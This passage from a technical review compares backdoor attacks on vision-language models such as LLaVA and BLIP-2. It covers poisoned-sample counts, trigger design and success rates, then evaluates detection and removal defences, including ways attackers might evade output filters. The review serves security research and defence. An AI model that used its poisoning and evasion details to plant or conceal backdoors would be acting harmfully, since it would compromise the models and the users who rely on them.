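| LLaVA, OK-VQA | 34.23 | 35.16 | +0.93 |

In captioning, VLOOD led by about one point on Flickr8k and had no lead on Flickr30k. It did worse than plain fine-tuning in three of four question-answering tests. On triggered images from Flickr8k, VLOOD led BadVLM by 0.79 BLEU@4 points on BLIP and 0.15 on BLIP-2. None of these differences is close to the gap between 115.0 and 50.0.

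The comparison is fair in one respect, since every method was trained on one dataset and tested on another, but it doesn't replicate VLOOD's main experiment. Lyu and colleagues attacked a model they had tuned on a particular dataset, and distillation preserved what the model had learned from that tuning. Tran and Nguyen seem to have started from general pretrained models, which had no dataset-specific style to lose, so distillation had less to preserve. They also give no scores for the benign models, so we can't tell how much damage either attack did.

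Some of the dataset labels in *Phantasia* are inconsistent. Tran and Nguyen's main results list a VQA score of 59.68 and an attack success rate of 55.18 for their own attack on VQAv2, but their defence experiment lists the same two numbers under OK-VQA. The main results are probably correct, because three further experiments repeat their OK-VQA figures (34.45 and 73.07), and one would expect a lower score on questions that need outside knowledge. If so, the scores of 54.96 and 58.66 do belong to VQAv2. Tran and Nguyen also claim an improvement of 0.58 points over BadVLM on VQAv2, but that is the difference from VLOOD, and the difference from BadVLM is 2.31. None of this changes the comparison between VLOOD and BadVLM, but it is a reason to check the numbers before quoting them.

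Tran and Nguyen also ran VLOOD in its original form, with the inserted phrase, before testing a defence against it. The trigger worked 93.2% of the time. This is lower than the 99.9% that Lyu and colleagues report, but it is the clearest independent confirmation that the basic attack works.

### Re-runs on LLaVA and Qwen3-VL

Lyu claims that VLOOD improves on the comparison attacks across all three captioning datasets. Shen and colleagues found a different pattern when they ran the attacks on LLaVA-1.5. Their team includes VLOOD's lead author, so the test is not fully independent, but bias against VLOOD is unlikely to explain a poor result.

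| Dataset | Benign CIDEr | BadNet CIDEr | VLOOD CIDEr | BadNet attack success | VLOOD attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 104.8 | 92.0 | 101.5 | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Flickr30k | 92.9 | 86.5 | 81.1 | 81.8% | 98.8% |
| COCO | 137.8 | 134.8 | 108.3 | 55.5% | 99.2% |

VLOOD preserved the quality of captions for clean images better than BadNet on Flickr8k, but worse on Flickr30k and much worse on COCO. Its trigger was more reliable than BadNet's on the two larger datasets. This reliability doesn't justify the loss of caption quality on COCO, because the version of AnyDoor in the same test worked on every triggered image and still scored 135.4 on clean images.

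Shen and colleagues describe VLOOD as a method for out-of-domain training and assume that attackers using other methods have the victim's data. If only VLOOD trained on substitute data, the comparison with BadNet reflects a difference in data as well as in method. The results would then be useful evidence about the effect of the data. VLOOD scored 3.3 points below the benign model on Flickr8k, 11.8 below on Flickr30k and 29.5 below on COCO. This fits the expectation that substitute data covers COCO's wide range of pictures worst. The VLOOD paper's main example, a Flickr8k model attacked with COCO data, would then be the easiest case.

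The most independent evidence comes from a paper about defences, *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They implanted six backdoors in LLaVA-1.5 and the more recent Qwen3-VL, changing only the adaptor. They altered VLOOD so that the target text, "you have been hacked lol", replaced the whole response. Their version can therefore show what happens to clean inputs, but not whether VLOOD keeps a triggered caption faithful to the image.

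| Model and task | BadNet, clean score | VLOOD, clean score | BadNet attack success | VLOOD attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, COCO captions | 120.70 | 120.88 | 99.38% | 98.70% |
| Qwen3-VL, COCO captions | 128.38 | 127.73 | 99.32% | 91.48% |
| LLaVA-1.5, VQAv2 | 74.84 | 41.60 | 99.86% | 94.18% |
| Qwen3-VL, VQAv2 | 80.96 | 49.00 | 96.34% | 94.70% |

In captioning, VLOOD and the white patch perform about equally. In question answering, VLOOD's clean score was more than 30 points below BadNet's on both models. The other four attacks scored within about 1.5 points of BadNet, so the problem is specific to VLOOD or to this version of it. In Lyu and colleagues' own experiment on VQAv2, VLOOD scored only 5.2 points below the benign model.

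If Liu and colleagues trained VLOOD on OK-VQA, the model would have seen almost no yes-or-no questions, and it may have stopped answering them properly. It may also have given the target text instead of an answer to some clean questions, which would then score zero. That can't have happened often in captioning, where the clean scores held up. A mistake in adapting the method is also possible. The false activation rate and separate scores for each type of question would distinguish between these explanations, but Liu and colleagues report neither.

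## How much data each kind of attacker needs

In VLOOD's main experiments, the attacker has 3,000 pairs of substitute data. An attacker who runs the training can put the trigger on half the examples, so even a small collection may be enough. A data contributor has a harder task because the victim mixes their samples with thousands of others.

### The model supplier

Lyu and colleagues attacked their Flickr8k captioning model with seven amounts of COCO data, from 1,000 to 5,000 pairs. If each pair had a triggered copy, as in the main experiment, the model trained on twice as many examples as the first column shows.

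| COCO pairs | CIDEr, clean inputs | BLEU@4, clean inputs | CIDEr, triggered inputs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 110.3 | 34.7 | 113.3 | 0.999 |
| 1,500 | 112.2 | 35.6 | 112.0 | 0.999 |
| 2,000 | 114.0 | 35.9 | 112.1 | 0.999 |
| 2,500 | 113.1 | 36.0 | 110.7 | 0.999 |
| 3,000 | 115.0 | 36.9 | 110.7 | 0.999 |
| 4,000 | 113.3 | 35.8 | 110.5 | 0.999 |
| 5,000 | 106.1 | 33.1 | 111.4 | 0.999 |

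The backdoor activated on 99.9% of triggered images at every size tested, down to 1,000 pairs. The minimum needed may be well below that, since nobody tested a smaller number.

The quality of clean captions varied more. With 1,500 to 4,000 pairs, clean CIDEr scores differed by at most 2.8 points, less than the 3.5-point difference between two apparently identical VLOOD settings elsewhere in the paper, so the peak at 3,000 pairs may be partly luck. The lower scores at the two ends are less likely to be luck, since they were 4.7 points below the peak with 1,000 pairs and 8.9 points below it with 5,000.

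Over this range, the amount of data affects how well the attacker hides the backdoor more than whether it works. The evidence on hiding is incomplete because Lyu and colleagues don't report false activation rates for the different dataset sizes. Their ablations showed that a clean CIDEr score of about 110 doesn't rule out target text in most captions of clean images.

Oddly, 5,000 pairs did worse than 1,000. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the triggered samples gained too much influence and the model overfitted. But if every pair had a triggered copy, the triggered share was one half at every size, and overfitting usually decreases with more data. Another possible explanation is the changing weight $\lambda$. The first pass probably uses only triggered examples. If so, it is five times as long with 5,000 pairs as with 1,000, and does more damage that distillation must then repair.

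The damage may be mostly to wording, since the METEOR score, which gives credit for synonyms, was 30.6 with both 3,000 and 5,000 pairs. Chance could also explain some of the drop.

These numbers come from the easier of VLOOD's two captioning directions. According to Shen and colleagues, the Flickr8k training split has 30,000 image-text pairs, so 3,000 substitute pairs are a tenth of what the victim used. COCO's training split has 566,747 pairs, about 190 times the 3,000 Flickr8k pairs that Lyu and colleagues used to attack the COCO model. Lyu and colleagues did not vary the amount of data in that direction, or in question answering, where VLOOD damaged clean performance most. An attacker might need more than 1,000 pairs in those cases.

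### The data contributor

A data contributor may need few samples. In VL-Trojan, from early 2024, Liang and colleagues altered 116 samples chosen at random from the victim's own tuning set, which made OpenFlamingo mention a banana for 99.82% of triggered COCO images. The trigger combined an image patch they designed with a short piece of text in the instructions.

Tests with fewer samples show how much the trigger's design matters. The sample counts for the two smaller shares follow from the size of the tuning set.

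| Altered samples | Share of the tuning set | BadNet, attack success | VL-Trojan, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | 0.5% | 37.3% | 99.8% |
| 58 | 0.25% | 0.7% | 97.9% |
| 23 | 0.1% | Close to zero | Over 80% |

Halving the number of samples almost eliminated BadNet's backdoor but barely affected VL-Trojan's. With 58 samples, the designed patch worked 96.7% of the time without the text trigger, while the text trigger alone worked 1.0% of the time. The trainable parts need few examples to learn the association because the designed patch already stands out in the frozen encoder's output.

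In a test with a different tuning task, spotting the differences between two pictures, 116 of roughly 72,500 samples were altered. VL-Trojan's trigger still worked 99.98% of the time when the model captioned COCO images. BadNet's success rate fell from 37.3% in the captioning experiment to 26.8%, but Blended's rose from 30.7% to 37.2%, so changing the task doesn't reliably weaken a backdoor. The share of altered samples was about two thirds lower than in the captioning experiment, yet VL-Trojan was no less successful. This suggests that the number of altered samples matters more than their share, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

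*BackdoorVLM* reports more sobering results for simple patches. The attacker adds about 200 (roughly 1%) or 1,000 (roughly 5%) altered examples to a clean tuning set of 20,000. The trigger is a 30 by 30 pixel square of random noise. The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5 displayed the target behaviour when training updated the adaptor and the language model but not the image encoder. Rates without the trigger are in brackets.

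| Target behaviour | About 200 altered samples | About 1,000 altered samples |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | 0.0% (0.0%) | 99.3% (0.1%) |
| Add a fixed phrase at the end | 0.0% (0.0%) | 95.5% (0.0%) |
| Comply with a harmful request | 32.3% (26.1%) | 97.1% (0.4%) |
| Call a car a banana | 17.1% (11.2%) | 64.8% (0.7%) |
| Respond as if the image were the *Mona Lisa* | 0.6% (0.2%) | 59.5% (0.5%) |

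The row for the fixed phrase can be roughly compared with VLOOD, which uses the same phrase and also has a square of random noise as its patch. With about 1,000 triggered samples in each, the phrase appeared 95.5% of the time in *BackdoorVLM* and 99.9% of the time in VLOOD, where the attacker controlled the training. The comparison is rough because the models and the trained parts differ, and because *BackdoorVLM* counts a success only if the phrase comes at the very end.

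With other triggers, 200 samples were enough for LLaVA-1.5. It refused every request that contained the made-up word "BadMagic", and 97.3% of requests with a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended over the whole image. The faint picture worked on only 64.3% of requests to Qwen2.5-VL. Whether 1% poisoning is enough therefore depends on the trigger, the target behaviour and the model.

Most of the altered samples in *BackdoorVLM* come from 1,000 extra dialogues in LLaVA-Instruct-158K, which also supplied part of the victim's clean tuning set. The attacker shares a data source with the victim but doesn't need the victim's exact examples.

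An attacker who controls the loss can make up for a shortage of altered samples by giving them more weight. Shen and colleagues show this with an attack whose trigger is an ordinary object or scene instead of a patch. On Flickr8k, raising the share of altered samples from 1% to 2% increased the attack success rate for one such trigger from 16.7% to about 60%. Success also rose steadily when they kept the share fixed and increased the weight of the altered samples in the loss from 1 to 30, with less harm to clean captions. A data contributor can't change that weight and can only add more samples or design a better trigger.

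### Altered images with unaltered captions

Guo and colleagues' CBV attack, which changes only images, needs a larger share of the data than VL-Trojan. The attacker uses a public image generator to add features of a triggered image to an ordinary photograph, which keeps its correct caption. The victim's model learns to associate those features with the words of that caption. In the experiments, the attacker tried to make the model write "dog" where a triggered picture shows a person.

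When the attacker altered 5% of the samples, the attack worked on 83.8% to 87.7% of triggered images across four captioning models. On LLaVA-1.5, the success rate was 60% with 2% of the samples altered and close to 80% with 4%.

Guo and colleagues report percentages but not sample counts. Five percent of COCO's full training split would be about 28,000 samples, far more than VL-Trojan's 116, though the number would be lower if they tuned the models on a smaller selection. They appear to have altered samples from the same datasets they used to tune the victims, although they do not say so explicitly. CBV shows that an attacker can succeed without knowledge of the model, but it is therefore weak evidence about whether an attacker can succeed without suitable data.

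They also tried five older attacks that were designed for image or video classifiers and leave labels unchanged. One of these, Narcissus (Zeng et al., 2023), worked on 5.4% to 12.5% of triggered inputs across the captioning and question-answering tests. Even these low figures may be too high, because an output counts as a success if it contains the word "dog", and some photographs of people also contain dogs.

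Guo and colleagues argue that a classifier only has to learn an image's class, while a caption depends on much more of the image's content. Whatever the reason, sample counts from classifier research are a poor guide to vision-language models, at least for this type of attack.

### When the altered samples look foreign

If a data contributor's samples look different from the victim's data, the contributor faces a problem that VLOOD's attacker avoids. Suppose a hospital tunes a model on X-rays, and an attacker contributes holiday photographs that all carry the patch and the target text. The training set then contains no X-rays with the patch and no holiday photographs without it.

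| | With the patch | Without the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday photographs | Target text | Absent from training |
| X-rays | Absent from training | Ordinary report |

The model can fit every training example by linking the target text either to the patch or to holiday photographs. If it links the text to holiday photographs, the attack fails on X-rays with the patch, which are the images the attacker cares about.

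How well the unfamiliar style predicts the target text depends on how many clean examples share it:

$$P(\text{target text} \mid \text{foreign style}) = \frac{M}{M+n}$$

If a tuning set has $M$ altered foreign samples and $n$ clean samples in the same style, the probability that a sample in that style is altered is $M/(M+n)$. With 116 altered photographs and no clean ones, the probability is 1, so style alone identifies the altered samples. In VLOOD, every COCO picture appears once with the patch and once without it, so the probability is one half and the model has to use the patch. VL-Trojan's altered samples look like the other 99.5% of the tuning set, so style is almost useless for identifying them.

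None of these studies tests a data contributor with foreign images, but *BackdoorVLM* gives evidence of a similar failure. In the attack that makes a model call cars bananas, the training data included pictures of cars both with and without the patch. With about 200 altered samples, LLaVA-1.5 called cars bananas in 17.1% of cases with the patch and 11.2% without it, while the benign model never did. The model had therefore learned to respond largely to cars themselves and relatively little to the patch. With about 1,000 altered samples, the rate without the patch fell to 0.7%.

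A second experiment in *BackdoorVLM* gave models two triggers at once, a word and an image patch. After training on about 200 samples with both, LLaVA-1.5 refused all requests that contained only the word and none that contained only the patch, so it had learned to rely on the word alone.

Adding examples that paired only one of the two triggers with an ordinary response changed this, but the effect depended on the patch. With a patch in the style of VL-Trojan, LLaVA-1.5 refused 9.3% of requests with the word alone and 98.8% with both triggers. With a patch of random noise, it refused 79.1% with the word alone and 81.7% with both, so the patch still made little difference. A foreign image style might compete with the trigger in the same way, although style is a subtler clue than a made-up word.

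Anyone judging such an attack should check which images carried the trigger in the test. If the researchers pasted the patch onto more of the attacker's own photographs, a model that had learned only the style of those photographs would appear to have a working backdoor. The false activation rate on the victim's clean images wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it would be close to zero anyway. Two more tests would reveal it, one on the victim's kind of image with the patch and one on the attacker's kind without it.

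The 2025 study of domain shift by Siyuan Liang and colleagues deals most directly with mismatched training and test data. Later researchers have tested its attack, MABA, which combines changes to the text with a pattern blended into important parts of the image. In *BackdoorVLM*, a simplified version with 1% of the training samples altered made LLaVA-1.5 refuse every request containing both triggers, but also every request containing only the text trigger. Guo and colleagues report a 91.8% success rate for MABA in captioning on the same model. Neither test used altered samples from an unfamiliar source, so we can learn little from these figures about how well the attack copes with mismatched data.

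### The encoder supplier

*BackdoorVLM* re-runs BadVision, Liu and Zhang's attack on the image encoder, with LLaVA-1.5. The re-run uses the benchmark's own training images and the *Mona Lisa* as the target picture.

The altered encoder hardly changed the model's performance on clean inputs. Its CIDEr score was 105.4, compared with 106.1 for the benign model, and its VQA score was 76.5, compared with 76.7. But the model responded as if it had been shown the *Mona Lisa* for only 52.7% of triggered images. Ordinary tuning of the encoder on complete image-text examples, 5% of them altered, produced that response for 85.6%.

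That difference may come from working without text, since BadVision never checks what the language model generates from the altered encoder's output. The re-run covers one target and one model, and it counts a success only if the response names the picture's main concept. A vague description of a portrait might not qualify, even if the encoder had largely done what the attacker wanted. So 52.7% is not necessarily the most BadVision can achieve.

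### A word missing from the attacker's data

Foreign data may also lack the object the attacker wants to target. In December 2025, Shen and colleagues removed every training example whose text contained the word "cat", then tested whether an attacker could use the remaining data to stop a model from recognising cats.

The attacker temporarily adds a second output layer that expresses the model's internal state as the strengths of about 100 named concepts. The attacker then finds the concepts that contribute most to the word "cat" and trains the model to suppress them, while keeping the outputs of the new and original layers similar. After training, the attacker discards the new layer. The finished model has its original structure but tends to describe a cat as a dog or another animal.

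The attack on LLaVA-1.5 succeeded more often with larger datasets. Success meant that the caption omitted the word "cat" where the clean model would have used it.

| Dataset | Training pairs before removing cats | Success | CIDEr, clean model | CIDEr, attacked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 30,000 | 34.1% | 104.8 | 96.6 |
| Flickr30k | 145,000 | 70.5% | 94.0 | 91.2 |
| COCO | 566,747 | 98.9% | 137.9 | 118.5 |

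Shen and colleagues conclude that larger datasets help the attack generalise to missing labels. Size is probably not the whole explanation, because the same method suppressed the word "woman" 76.7% of the time on Flickr8k. On that dataset, "cat" was suppressed 98.9% of the time with the temporary layer but only 34.1% with the original layer. The attacker could evidently change the concept without any cats in the data, but had difficulty transferring the change to the original layer, which is the one that remains.

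Shen and colleagues address a different problem from VLOOD's. They assume that the attacker has the training data and controls the training, and their attack needs no separate trigger because any picture of a cat activates it. The result still matters for an attacker without the victim's data, because it shows that leaving an object out of the tuning data doesn't protect what the model has already learned about it. The 19-point drop in CIDEr on COCO suggests that the attack also disrupted much of what the model had learned about other things.

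### The figures side by side

The success rates in the table aren't directly comparable because the attacks differ in their definitions of success, models and training methods. "Victim's own set" means that the attacker altered some of the examples the victim used to tune the model.

| Attack | Attacker's access | Altered samples | Source of the samples | Success | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
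| VLOOD | Whole model and its training | 1,000 to 5,000, plus clean copies | COCO, for a Flickr8k model | 99.9% | Output contains the fixed phrase |
| VL-Trojan | Reads the image encoder | 116 (0.5%) | Victim's own set | 99.8% | Output contains "banana" |
| CBV | None to the model | 5%; count not given | Apparently the victim's own set | 83.8–87.7% in captioning | Output contains "dog" |
| Noise patch in *BackdoorVLM* | None to the model | About 200 (1%) | A collection the victim also used | 0.0% | Output ends with the fixed phrase |
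| Noise patch in *BackdoorVLM* | None to the model | About 1,000 (5%) | A collection the victim also used | 95.5% | Output ends with the fixed phrase |
| BadVision, re-run in *BackdoorVLM* | Image encoder and its training | Images only; count not given | The benchmark's training images | 52.7% | Output names the target picture's main concept |
| Suppression of "cat" (Shen and colleagues) | Whole model, its training and the data | No triggered samples; up to 566,747 ordinary pairs | Victim's own set, without cats | 34.1–98.9% | "Cat" disappears from the caption |

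## Testing whether the backdoor can be detected or removed

Lyu and colleagues tested VLOOD against two defences, Spectral Signatures and Beatrix. Both search a training set for altered samples to delete before training. With either defence, the target text still appeared in 99.9% of triggered outputs, the same rate as with no defence. Neither defence suits the attack, however, so this result is not strong evidence that the backdoor is hard to find.

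### Filters for training data

Spectral Signatures, a method from 2018, looks for samples that differ from the rest in a shared way. It takes the vector $r_i$ that a model computes for each sample, subtracts the average $\bar r$, and finds the direction $v$ in which the vectors vary most. Each sample then gets the score

$$\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

and the filter deletes the samples with the highest scores.

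This works best when altered samples are rare. Suppose they make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the data and the trigger moves a vector by a distance $d$ along $v$. The overall mean lies $\varepsilon d$ from the clean mean and $(1-\varepsilon)d$ from the triggered mean. Ignoring other differences, clean samples score $\varepsilon^2d^2$ and triggered ones $(1-\varepsilon)^2d^2$. If 5% of the samples carry the trigger, they score 361 times as high as clean ones. In VLOOD's training set the share is one half, so both groups score the same. If Lyu and colleagues ran the filter on that set, it had little chance of working.

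They give a different explanation, that Spectral Signatures examines vectors from the image encoder while the backdoor acts on the text. That may also be true, but the encoder stays frozen in VLOOD and the Q-Former receives only its output, so the patch must change that output in some way.

Beatrix, from 2022, checks which features are active together by multiplying a sample's features in pairs and arranging the products in a table called a Gram matrix. A trigger may keep two features within their normal ranges but make both high at once, which makes their product unusual. Beatrix found only 3.57% of VLOOD's triggered samples. Lyu and colleagues explain that it checks class labels one at a time to find the attacker's target class, but captions have no classes.

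The attack's success rate after filtering is a poor measure of either detector. Beatrix caught 3.57% of the 3,000 triggered samples, or about 107, which left about 2,893. VLOOD worked just as well with 1,000 pairs, so even a filter that caught two thirds of the triggered samples might not have lowered the success rate.

Beatrix can do better on other attacks, even without class labels. Prodhan and colleagues tested it on FreqDoor, their attack with a trigger in the frequency spectrum, and set the threshold to flag 5% of clean samples. It caught 57.6% of triggered samples on BLIP-2, 21.6% on InstructBLIP and 5.0% on LLaVA, where it was no better than guessing.

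The BLIP-2 result needs checking, though. Prodhan and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.990, which is the probability that the detector scores a random triggered sample higher than a random clean one. But a detector that catches 57.6% of triggered samples at a 5% false alarm rate can have an AUROC of at most $0.05 \times 0.576 + 0.95 \times 1 \approx 0.979$, so the two figures can't both come from the same set of scores.

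The main weakness of VLOOD's defence tests is that the user would have no data to filter, because the attacker publishes only the finished model and not the altered samples. Filtering could help against someone who contributes altered data, but not against the malicious model supplier in VLOOD.

### Looking for odd words in the output

A user can always read what the model writes. Tran and Nguyen adapted a defence called ONION, which removes suspicious words from text prompts, to work on a model's outputs. Their version, ONION-R, uses a second language model, LLaMA-2, to judge how natural a sentence is. The measure is perplexity:

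$$\mathrm{PPL}(s) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(s_t \mid s_{<t})\Big)$$

Perplexity is low when the judge finds each word easy to predict from the words before it. ONION-R gives word $i$ the score

$$F_i = \mathrm{PPL}(s) - \mathrm{PPL}(s_{\setminus i})$$

where $s_{\setminus i}$ is the sentence without that word. A high score means that the sentence becomes much more natural once the word is gone.

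In an example with invented numbers, the caption "a brown dog bad model with backdoor injection runs across the grass" has a perplexity of 400. Removing "backdoor" lowers the perplexity to 260, so that word scores 140, while removing "dog" raises it to 430, so "dog" scores −30. ONION-R deletes "backdoor", which has the highest score, and repeats the calculation on the shorter caption.

Suppose ONION-R then deletes "injection" and "bad", and the perplexity drops to 95, below the threshold of 100 that Tran and Nguyen use. The caption is now "a brown dog model with runs across the grass". Finally, ONION-R deletes any words left between the first and last deletions. This removes "model with" and restores "a brown dog runs across the grass".

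When Tran and Nguyen re-ran VLOOD in its original form, ONION-R cut the attack's success rate from 93.2% to 2.9%. It cut TrojVLM's from 98.2% to 1.8%.

These figures don't show that ONION-R restored the captions. If an attack succeeds only when the complete phrase appears, as in VLOOD, deleting one word of the phrase counts as a full defence, even when "bad model with" is still there. Tran and Nguyen don't report how good the filtered captions were in this test, or how often ONION-R deletes words from clean captions. Short answers are particularly at risk because the perplexity of a one-word answer is one divided by the word's probability. If "dog" has a probability of 0.001, its perplexity is 1,000, and deleting it leaves no answer. Running the filter on a benign model's outputs would show how much harm it does.

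The target text also makes the test easy, because "Bad model with backdoor injection" is a strange phrase to find in the middle of a caption. An attacker could instead choose a fluent sentence and put it at the end, and nobody has shown that ONION-R would detect VLOOD in that case.

Even so, the result undermines Lyu and colleagues' claim that the backdoor stays discreet, because a simple program can find the inserted text even when the caption describes the photograph correctly.

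### Blending the image with others

Tran and Nguyen's other defence, STRIP-P, adapts a method for image classifiers called STRIP. It mixes the input image half and half with each of five other images and gives the blends to the model. The captions should change from blend to blend if the input image is clean, but stay the same if it carries a strong trigger that makes the model write a fixed sentence.

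STRIP-P compares the outputs by their perplexities. Five blends of a clean image might produce captions with perplexities of 30, 55, 80, 42 and 63, while blends of a triggered image all produce the same sentence, with a perplexity of 50. The variance is about 296 for the clean image and zero for the triggered one.

Tran and Nguyen describe the method in terms of variance, but their published algorithm returns the mean. The means in this example are 54 and 50, which would hardly separate the two images. The mean helps only if the attacker's sentence is much more or less natural than ordinary captions.

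STRIP-P separated nearly all triggered images from clean ones for AnyDoor and Shadowcast. It may do worse against VLOOD, which Tran and Nguyen didn't include in this test. A VLOOD caption contains a description as well as the fixed phrase, so its perplexity can change with each blend. Blending also fades the patch by half, which might stop the patch from triggering the backdoor.

The closest evidence comes from FreqDoor, which also inserts a phrase into an otherwise normal response. The original STRIP caught 60.0% of FreqDoor's triggered samples on BLIP-2 and 50.6% on InstructBLIP, with about 5% false alarms. On LLaVA, it flagged a larger share of clean samples (53.1%) than triggered ones (34.4%).

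Tran and Nguyen also report that attacks with natural-sounding outputs can escape both ONION-R and STRIP-P.

### Blocking the trigger inside the model

*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) presents CleanSight, a defence that examines how the language model processes the image. The model's attention mechanism gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much it contributes to the next one. Zhang and colleagues found that a trigger makes the model give unusually high weight to image tokens and less to the prompt.

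For each head in a few middle layers, CleanSight divides the total attention on the image tokens by the total on the prompt tokens. It collects these ratios in a vector $s$ and calculates how far they are from normal:

$$d(s) = \left\lVert \frac{s-\mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert_2$$

The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from a small set of clean images. If the distance exceeds a threshold, such as the 99th percentile of the clean images' distances, CleanSight finds the image tokens with the highest attention and blocks them for the rest of the model's answer.

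Zhang and colleagues tested CleanSight on LLaVA-1.5 with six attacks, including TrojVLM and VLOOD. Each attack used 3,000 training examples, half of which contained the trigger. They report that CleanSight clearly outperformed defences that alter an image's pixels. In a separate experiment, they spread the model's attention evenly over all image tokens, and the backdoor stopped working even though the patch was still in the image.

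A threshold at the 99th percentile flags about 1% of clean images. If a service receives 10,000 images a day and ten carry a trigger, CleanSight would flag about 100 clean images. Even if it also caught all ten triggered images, only about one alarm in eleven would be real. These false alarms do limited harm, because each one removes only a few image tokens and the user still gets an answer. The false alarm rate could be much higher if the reference images differ from the ones users send.

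Blurring or compressing images is simpler, but the results vary widely. In Prodhan and colleagues' tests on Flickr8k, blurring cut FreqDoor's success rate on LLaVA from 98.4% to 8.5%, but only from 99.8% to 75.9% on InstructBLIP. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the pixels hardly weakened the backdoors they examined in LLaVA. FreqDoor's trigger is a set of fine changes to the frequency spectrum, which blurring tends to destroy, so the FreqDoor results don't apply to VLOOD's patch.

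### What the original data can reveal

A defender who has the original data can check how the backdoored model behaves on the victim's kind of input, which an attacker with only substitute data can't do. VLOOD's results suggest that this check is worth doing.

In captioning, VLOOD's false activation rate was 0.000 on all three datasets. In question answering, it was 0.021 on OK-VQA and 0.007 on VQAv2, so the target text occasionally appeared in answers to clean questions. If each question independently has a probability $f$ of producing the target text, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ questions is

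$$1-(1-f)^n$$

The chance is about 99% with 200 ordinary questions for OK-VQA and about 97% with 500 for VQAv2. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target text, since a phrase that keeps turning up in answers about unrelated pictures is suspicious.

The false activation rate may well be lower on the attacker's substitute data, because distillation trained the model to behave normally on those inputs. Lyu and colleagues don't report that rate, so this is a guess. If it is right, a user should test a downloaded model on images and questions from its intended use, not just on a popular public dataset.

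This advantage is limited because, in VLOOD's scenario, the party with the original data is usually the one that tuned the benign model, such as the museum with its photograph archive. The museum still has the benign model, so it does not need to repair the attacker's copy. Someone who downloaded that copy does need a defence, but may have only a few images of their own.

Lyu and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a patch that activates the backdoor. They didn't test it, and they expect the language model to make the search harder because it outputs separate tokens.

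### Removing the backdoor from the weights

Output filters and attention checks leave the backdoor in the model. Fine-tuning on clean examples may not remove it either. Those examples contain no patch, so the training loss never penalises the model's response to one. The backdoor disappears only if fine-tuning happens to change the weights it depends on.

The VLOOD ablations in which distillation disabled the backdoor show that it can prevent a backdoor from forming, but not that it can remove an established one. Distillation also requires the benign model, and a user who has that model can use it instead of the backdoored one.

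Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, studied what tuning does to a backdoored adaptor. They start with the update, the difference between the tuned weights and the public pretrained ones:

$$\Delta W = W_{bd} - W_{pre}$$

Singular value decomposition finds the directions in which this update is strongest. Yang and colleagues compared the five strongest directions with those of a benign update. For each of the six attacks they tried on LLaVA-1.5, including VLOOD, most directions were within 30 degrees of the benign ones, but one was more than 70 degrees away. When they removed that direction from the update, the attack success rate fell to about zero.

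Yang and colleagues then measured how much of the update along this direction survived four older defences, including clean fine-tuning. At least 93% of it, measured by squared size, remained after each one. This is only indirect evidence that the backdoor survives, because keeping this part of the update and discarding the rest produced only a weak backdoor. A defence could therefore leave this part intact and still disable the backdoor by changing other weights. But they also report that the older defences didn't reliably stop the attacks, which fits the expectation that clean fine-tuning is not enough.

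Their own method, OrthoPurify, removes the direction itself:

$$W_{pur} = W_{bd} - \Delta W_{bd}\, D D^{\top}$$

Here the columns of $D$ are the suspicious directions, which are those more than 50 degrees from the benign ones. For example, if the update is (3, 4) and the suspicious direction is (0, 1), the calculation leaves (3, 0). After this step, at most 17% of the update along the suspicious directions remained.

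Since a user normally has no benign model to compare with, OrthoPurify makes a rough substitute by tuning the pretrained adaptor on clean examples for 2 to 16 steps. Two steps of eight examples each, 16 examples in total, were enough to find almost the same directions as with a fully tuned benign model. Yang and colleagues report that the method brings attack success rates close to zero on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL without harming normal performance.

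Liu and colleagues also use the pretrained weights. They found that a backdoored projection is unusually sensitive to small disturbances, so their method identifies its most sensitive output channels and resets them to their pretrained values. They too report attack success rates near zero and preserved performance on clean inputs.

Zhifang Zhang and Lei Feng co-wrote the papers on OrthoPurify, CleanSight and the method of Liu and colleagues, so the three aren't independent confirmations. *BackdoorVLM*, which might have provided an outside comparison, acknowledges that it doesn't systematically cover detection or removal.

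*Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a way to clean a model without a clean dataset. The defender hides some image tokens, which can stop the trigger from working, and lets the model rewrite the altered responses. Tuning on the rewritten data then removes the backdoor. The method applies to diffusion language models, which don't write their output one token after another, so it may not work for BLIP-2 or LLaVA. It also needs examples to rewrite, and someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have the attacker's training set.

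### The untested case

None of these results establishes what happens when the attacker uses substitute data. In Yang and colleagues' basic setup, the adaptor learns its task and the backdoor together, starting from the pretrained weights. VLOOD's attacker further trains an already tuned model on different data. The final update therefore combines the victim's tuning, the shift towards the substitute data and the backdoor.

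This could help or hinder OrthoPurify, depending on the defender's data. If the defender has clean examples from the original dataset, OrthoPurify might also flag the shift towards the substitute data, and removing that shift would probably do no harm. If the examples come from elsewhere, OrthoPurify might misidentify part of the victim's own tuning as the backdoor and remove that instead.

A direct test could start with the Flickr8k model that Lyu and colleagues attacked using COCO. Researchers would fine-tune one copy on clean Flickr8k pairs and another on the same number of clean COCO pairs, recording the attack success rate, false activation rate and clean CIDEr score after each pass. Repeating the test with a few dozen, a few hundred and a few thousand pairs would show how much the original data helps a defender and how much is needed.
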